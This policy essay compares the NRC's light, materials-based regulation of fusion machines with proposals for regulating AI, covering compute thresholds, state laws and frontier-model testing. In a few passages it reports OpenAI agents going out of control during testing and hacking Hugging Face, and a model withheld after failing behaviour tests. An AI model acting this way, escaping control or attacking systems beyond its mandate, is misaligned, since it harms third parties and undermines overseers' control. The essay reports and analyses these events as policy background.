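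Applicants to the NRC would normally have to submit an environmental report as well. The agency would prepare a full environmental impact statement only if the circumstances called for one. States will license most commercial fusion plants, as Power Magazine notes. They would have to adopt nearly identical definitions of a fusion machine, but they do not have to copy the environmental requirements. Several have comparable environmental laws of their own, but a company could face a less thorough review in a state that does not.

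### Bomb material and exports

The commissioners had asked the staff to consider export controls and design features against misuse, but the 2026 draft proposes neither. The NRC argues that fusion machines do not use or produce nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, so they do not need International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks. The Commerce Department already controls exports of the machines, and the NRC controls exports of tritium. The NRC says IAEA safeguards would apply automatically if an operator placed uranium around a machine to absorb its neutrons.

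The Breakthrough Institute sees a gap here, because it thinks fusion has "significant proliferation potential". The NRC's answer works for an operator who declares the uranium. It is less convincing for a foreign buyer who hides it, because inspectors would have no routine reason to visit a plant that officially contains no nuclear material. A design that left no room for uranium near the neutrons would help in this case. The NRC has at least asked for comments on export controls, which keeps that question open.

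The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank in Washington, supports the materials approach, largely because it wants American companies to beat China to commercial fusion. It wants the Commerce Department to stay in charge of exports, as the draft provides. It also suggests that the NRC consider collecting information about suppliers, especially those in adversary countries, though the draft does not require this. It says that fusion machines produce mainly short-lived waste, while the NRC says it cannot yet tell which substances will pose the greatest risk.

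### The states go first

In May 2026 Axios reported that the NRC could issue the final rule as soon as that autumn. A month later CATF expected it in 2027. The NRC had not issued the rule by early December 2026, so it is not yet clear what the agency will change in response to these comments. Congress has given the NRC until the end of 2027. In the meantime states can license fusion machines under their existing materials rules or write new ones.

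Tennessee filed new regulations for fusion machines in March 2026, and on June 9 it became the first state to have its own, according to ANS's *Tennessee fusion regulations take effect*. Type One Energy, a Knoxville company, had already applied for a licence. It plans to build at Bull Run, the site of a retired coal plant belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Its machines are stellarators, which use twisted magnetic coils to hold the hot fuel in place.

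Type One Energy (2026) announced the application on January 29, and Tennessee's governor announced the licence on August 31, so the review took about seven months. But the company had been sharing design information with the state since February 2024, which gave regulators about two and a half years to get to know the project.

Accounts differ on what the licence permits. The state's announcement, which Type One Energy reprinted as *Tennessee Announces First License for Commercial Fusion*, describes a licence to "operate nuclear fusion machines" at Bull Run. World Nuclear News reported that the licence was for building the power plant. Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026) says it allows the company to break ground on the first phase. *Tennessee approves license for nuclear fusion facility in Clinton* (Friedman, 2026) describes that phase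 as a research and development facility, with the power plant to follow.

Type One's plans support the narrower reading. Its first machine, Infinity One, is a prototype that will not supply the grid and should start up in 2029. The 400-megawatt power plant, Infinity Two, is still in conceptual design, according to NEI Magazine, and the company hopes to have it running by 2034. When Type One applied, the state's environment commissioner said the application would lay the groundwork for "subsequent submissions", and the company's chief executive later called the licence an "initial" one. Tennessee has probably not yet judged the safety of a full-size power station, so the seven months are better evidence of how quickly a state can license a prototype than of how quickly it can license a power station.

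Tennessee was also first only in a limited sense. World Nuclear News reported that in June, Washington State's health department gave Helion two licences for its planned Orion power plant, one for radioactive materials and one for radioactive air emissions. Helion says this made it the first company in the world with the regulatory approvals to build and operate a fusion power plant. In November, New Mexico licensed Pacific Fusion to run a machine at its research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque.

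Some of these states are promoting the industry that they regulate. Tennessee offers tax breaks and multimillion-dollar grants to companies like Type One, according to Friedman, and the head of the department that issued the licence praised it for strengthening the state's reputation as a nuclear hub. Nuclear News' *RIC panel discusses pathway to fusion commercialization* (2026) reported that a state health official in Virginia, where Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a plant near Richmond, advised regulators to show communities "that you are delivering the same message that the industry is delivering". She was discussing how to clear up confusion between fission and fusion, but a regulator who seems to speak for a company may find it hard to reassure people after an accident. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

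The NRC's periodic reviews of state programmes offer some protection, and it has set up a standing committee to track how states license fusion machines. It also points out that states have safely regulated laboratory-scale fusion for more than 25 years. But no regulator has experience with a commercial fusion plant, because none is operating. In May, executives at General Fusion and Inertia, two of the companies trying to build such plants, would say only that they expected to have one between 2030 and 2040.

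## Should AI be regulated the way fusion is?

Several people who favour light rules for fusion also write about AI, but none of them appears to have argued in print that governments should treat AI as the NRC treated fusion. They have welcomed the fusion decision or criticized fission rules, and have given advice on AI in separate works.

### What supporters of light rules have written

The fusion industry praised the decision most warmly. According to Physics World, the Fusion Industry Association said in 2023 that the commissioners "deserve commendation" because fusion is not fission "and therefore should not be regulated as such". Greg Twinney, chief executive of General Fusion, told Axios in 2026 that fusion's rules could be "much, much, much, much lighter".

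The Breakthrough Institute, in *The NRC Picks a Regulatory Pathway for Fusion*, was more reserved. It agreed that Part 30 was adequate for the first machines but expected fusion to need its own framework later, with rules that specify the required results and leave the design to the company. It warned that in fission, developers of new reactors have had to request numerous exemptions from rules written for a single technology. It also conceded that a fusion framework would be hard to draft now because the machines differ so much.

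James Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, wrote about fusion for the Mercatus Center when the NRC staff released their 2022 draft, before the vote. He did not endorse any option. He called Part 30 "slightly less onerous" than the reactor rules and thought a hybrid might suit the industry better, though it could become complicated and favour some designs regardless of their merit. He also borrowed the technology analyst Adam Thierer's distinction between technologies "born free", in fields without regulation, and those "born in captivity", under old rules meant for something else. Broughel considered fusion a classic example of the second kind.

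HumanProgress, a website that promotes innovation, had earlier called for regulators to separate fusion entirely from fission and regulate fusion lightly. Works in Progress' *Taming the stars* (2023), published a month after the vote, is about fission. It blames fission's high costs largely on the principle that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. This standard depends partly on what a plant can afford, so regulators can demand more safety measures when energy prices rise, and they rarely drop them when prices fall. The article proposes letting states write their own fission rules, except on reactor containment and weapons proliferation. Fusion companies already have a milder version of this, since most states license radioactive materials.

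Thierer came closest to connecting nuclear rules with AI. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he cited the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power and other technologies, and warned against repeating the mistake. But he wrote this almost a year before the fusion vote. The National Interest (2025) also drew a lesson about AI from nuclear history, but from the 1950s and the rivalry with the Soviet Union.

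The case for regulating fusion lightly is different from the complaint about fission rules. In *What Would You Do?*, Vernon wants better fission rules but explains that operators have no "off" button for the heat from fission products. That hazard is real, though regulators may have overreacted to it. The commissioners gave fusion lighter rules because they thought its hazards were smaller. An argument for treating AI the same way would have to show that its hazards are smaller too.

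### The argument for copying the decision

Put together, the case for treating AI like fusion has four steps:

1. Classify a technology by the harm it can do, and ignore any name or reputation it shares with something more dangerous.
2. Use existing law wherever it can deal with that harm.
3. Settle the rules early, so that companies and investors know what to expect.
4. Revisit the rules if later versions prove more hazardous.

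Regulating AI the way fusion is regulated would leave most AI products under consumer, privacy, discrimination and product-safety law. There would be no new licensing agency without evidence that these laws were failing.

*Rules for Robots*, Broughel's 2023 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, takes a similar position without mentioning fusion or the NRC. Broughel wanted regulators to prove that a problem exists, define the result they want, and compare several remedies, including doing nothing. He expected AI licensing to protect large companies from small rivals and open-source developers. If Congress created a licence anyway, he wanted it to expire unless evidence showed it worked.

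Broughel made an exception for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. He thought the law could reasonably restrict, for example, software that would give people easy methods of producing dangerous pathogens. So his disagreement with supporters of stricter rules is partly about evidence. In 2023 he thought concrete evidence of existential risk was scarce and advanced general AI was still some way off. The evidence of dangerous behaviour, at least, is stronger now. Axios (2026) reported in September that a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, went out of control during testing and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

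### The case for treating AI like a reactor

Others have drawn the opposite lesson from nuclear power. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to create a federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). The agency would have licensed only the most powerful systems and could have withdrawn their licences. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in TIME that governments could regulate AI like nuclear energy. Under a reactor-style system, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator before going ahead.

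Altman has since moved away from this. By May 2025 he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". In June 2026 he lobbied Congress against requiring federal approval before a model's release, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. He wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government experts in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. After the Hugging Face incident, he said companies would have to slow their releases until their controls caught up.

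In October, Altman told Politico that he supports limits and testing requirements for frontier models, the most capable AI systems, but opposes licensing models a generation or two behind them, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026). He said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, but not the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control (Stanciuc, 2026). He still supports special rules for the strongest models but has dropped the broader licensing that critics feared. He also has a financial interest in fusion, having invested $375 million in Helion.

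Khlaaf's later work is more about nuclear safety than AI licensing. In a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf opposed weakening nuclear safety standards to supply data centres faster. They defended ALARA, which Works in Progress blames for fission's costs, and wrote that no scientific advance had yet proved fusion power feasible. They also drew on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr held that scientists can estimate a risk, but the level at which society must act on it also depends on what the public values. Altman's statement about accepting some harm is a judgement about how much risk society should accept, and the head of an AI company has no special authority to make it for everyone else.

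### Fusion has a unit of harm and AI does not

Regulators can estimate the worst case for fusion as a radiation dose, because the amount of tritium on site limits how much an accident could release. The estimates vary widely, but they all measure dose, and better data would narrow the range.

Nobody can calculate a similar limit for an AI model. The harm depends on what the model can do, who uses it, what other systems it can reach and how well those systems are protected. A cyberattack might interrupt one company's work for a few hours or disable a hospital network. Insurance gives a rough comparison between fusion and AI. Helion's lawyer told the NRC that ordinary insurers could cover fusion. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman in 2025 whether AI would end up with government insurance like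 nuclear power's. Altman replied that the government would probably be the insurer of last resort, but he was talking mainly about AI's economic scale and did not want the government to write OpenAI's insurance policies.

Lawmakers have therefore used training computation and company revenue as substitutes for hazard. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same revenue figure and gives companies 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

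Revenue shows what safety measures a company can afford, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Training computation is a better guide, because developers usually get more capable models by using more of it. But as training methods improve, the same ability takes less computation. If the amount needed halved each year, then after three years a company could match a model trained at the legal threshold of 10^26 operations with only an eighth as many, about 1.25 × 10^25. The new model would be just as capable of harm but would fall below the threshold. A fresh gram of tritium, by contrast, is equally radioactive in every machine.

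On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations as California does, those models fall outside the state's definition of a frontier model. The company would still have duties under the state's law if it had trained even one model above the threshold. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

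Broughel criticized computation limits in 2023 for assuming that more processing power meant more risk. Kaplan's figures support his doubts about the measure and suggest that the threshold now misses some of the models it was meant to cover, but they don't show that the models are safe.

Part 30 also starts with a proxy, the amount of tritium on site, and then applies the 1 rem test to companies above its threshold. AI laws have a similar first step in their computation and revenue thresholds, but no agreed second step. California's law describes the catastrophes it covers, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Developers must explain how they assess that risk, but they do not have to show that it is below a set level, and there is no accepted method for doing so.

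### Tiered AI laws resemble the option the NRC rejected

The fusion decision is a weaker model for sorting machines by hazard than its supporters suggest. The commissioners put all near-term fusion machines in one class because they judged the whole group to be low-risk, and Congress later defined that group without a size limit. The Fusion Industry Association also sorts machines by type in its slogan that fusion is not fission.

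The NRC staff's hybrid option would have sorted fusion facilities by hazard. *Part 53’s Blind Spot*, a 2026 law review post from the University of Miami, describes the hybrid as lighter oversight for early systems and stricter requirements as facilities grow. The laws in California and New York take roughly this approach to AI models. The European Union's AI Act also assigns systems to different risk levels, as Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn’t Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* notes. A closer copy of the NRC's decision would put a spam filter and the most capable hacking agent under the same basic rules, and tell officials to report if they expected more dangerous systems.

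Supporters of tiered AI laws therefore need to answer the arguments that defeated the hybrid. Commissioner Crowell thought setting criteria in advance would create uncertainty for developers, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2023) estimated the hybrid would have taken many more years to write. California avoided that delay by choosing a simple number, but it was overtaken within a year.

Their best answer is that a badly placed threshold does less damage when the duties above it are light. A fusion company that crossed the hybrid's threshold could have faced a federal hearing, limits on foreign investors and a much longer review. An AI company that crosses California's threshold has to publish documents and report incidents, which is a small expense for a firm with $500 million in revenue. If lawmakers later attach heavier duties to the same threshold, they will have to set it much more carefully.

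### Whether existing law is enough

Most uses of AI fall far below these thresholds and do not need frontier rules. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applicants must still obey discrimination law, and a carmaker remains responsible for the safety of its vehicles. Broughel made this point in his Competitive Enterprise Institute paper and added that existing agencies already have authority over many AI problems. According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, Thierer likewise wants experimentation to continue unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, with targeted laws to handle specific abuses.

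Commissioner Wright's reasoning about fusion is the strongest part of the comparison because it also applies to AI. A rule written to stop an AI system from attacking a power grid does not make a scheduling assistant safer.

But the existing law that covers fusion is stricter than the existing law that covers AI. Part 30 requires a licence in advance. Under privacy and consumer laws, a company can mostly release an AI product first and be punished later if it breaks the rules. There is no general licence requirement for possessing an AI model. If Congress copied Part 30 literally and required a licence to possess any model, it would regulate ordinary AI far more heavily than it does now.

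Laws about particular uses also have trouble with general-purpose models. The same model can summarize a contract, write software and look for weaknesses in someone else's network. If a bank uses the model for contracts, the bank regulator sees only that use, and nobody may be responsible for the third until an attack occurs. The loose equivalent in fusion is an operator placing uranium near the neutrons to make plutonium, which would require altering the plant and obtaining uranium. A user can misuse a general-purpose model just by giving it a new instruction, unless its safeguards prevent it.

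Most uses of AI are harmless, so they can be left to existing law. That still leaves open what the developer of a very capable model should have to do before giving millions of people access to it.

### Settling the rules early and changing them later

Early rules helped fusion companies because the NRC's decision removed most of the threat that they would be regulated as reactors. AI is largely "born free", in Thierer's terms, so early rules would usually add burdens. Broughel's advice fits this difference. He wrote that fusion had no clear legal path to a commercial plant and that the sooner the NRC made progress on its rules, the better. On AI he leaned towards waiting, since agencies already had authority in many cases.

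*Radical Optionality*, a paper on AI policy, proposes a course between waiting and regulating, in which governments prepare to regulate before they decide what the rules should be. They would build capable institutions, give them flexible powers and make sure they can get information from companies. The NRC had most of this before 2023. It had inspectors, state partners, authority over fusion and decades of experience with radioactive materials, so the commissioners could put off deciding how to regulate large fusion plants and still be able to decide later. A government without comparable expertise in AI takes a greater risk if it postpones its AI rules.

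Regulators also have less time to respond to AI than to fusion. Fusion power plants take years to design and build, so regulators will know about them well in advance. There will be few at first, and officials can order one to shut down. AI developers can release several new models a year, and if one of them publishes a model's internal parameters, other people can copy the model and it can't be recalled. In September 2026, Altman told Axios that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". Huxiu reported that OpenAI then held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it failed the company's own tests of whether it behaved as intended.

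That was a responsible decision, but OpenAI itself ran the tests and decided how to respond. Under the fusion order, the NRC's staff must tell the commissioners if they see a design with much greater hazards. California's equivalent is slower, because a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. A yearly review would suit fusion well, but AI developers could release several models between the discovery that a threshold has failed and any change in the law.

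### Two approaches to the strongest models

The federal government has taken a more direct approach to those models. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to let it test them up to 30 days before release. The process is formally voluntary, and the order says it creates no licensing requirement, but it has been less voluntary in practice. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

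The pressure had some effect on safety. Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards during the talks, and OpenAI made changes too, according to Fortune (2026). Altman said he approved of the testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick". But a fusion company can read the NRC's rules, including the 1 rem test, and know which agency will decide. An AI company negotiating over export controls has much less guidance, even if officials use their power sensibly.

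Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to enact a stricter system. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the company's proposed rules cover only frontier models.

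These proposals are closer to reactor licensing than to Part 30. A government that can block a training run can act before the model exists, much as the NRC can refuse a construction permit. Outside evaluators would examine the system itself, as NRC engineers do with a reactor design. Amodei's plan also covers harm that a model does before its release, which a pre-release check can miss. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked Hugging Face during testing, before the public had access to them.

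Broughel pointed out in 2023 that large companies can use their influence over a regulator to keep out competitors, and under Amodei's plan Anthropic would be helping to design rules for its own market. Clear limits on who must comply would reduce that danger, but the plan needs a good way to set them. A law that applied these powers only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations could have missed most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. Its drafters would need tests of what a model can do that are reliable enough to justify stopping a company's work.
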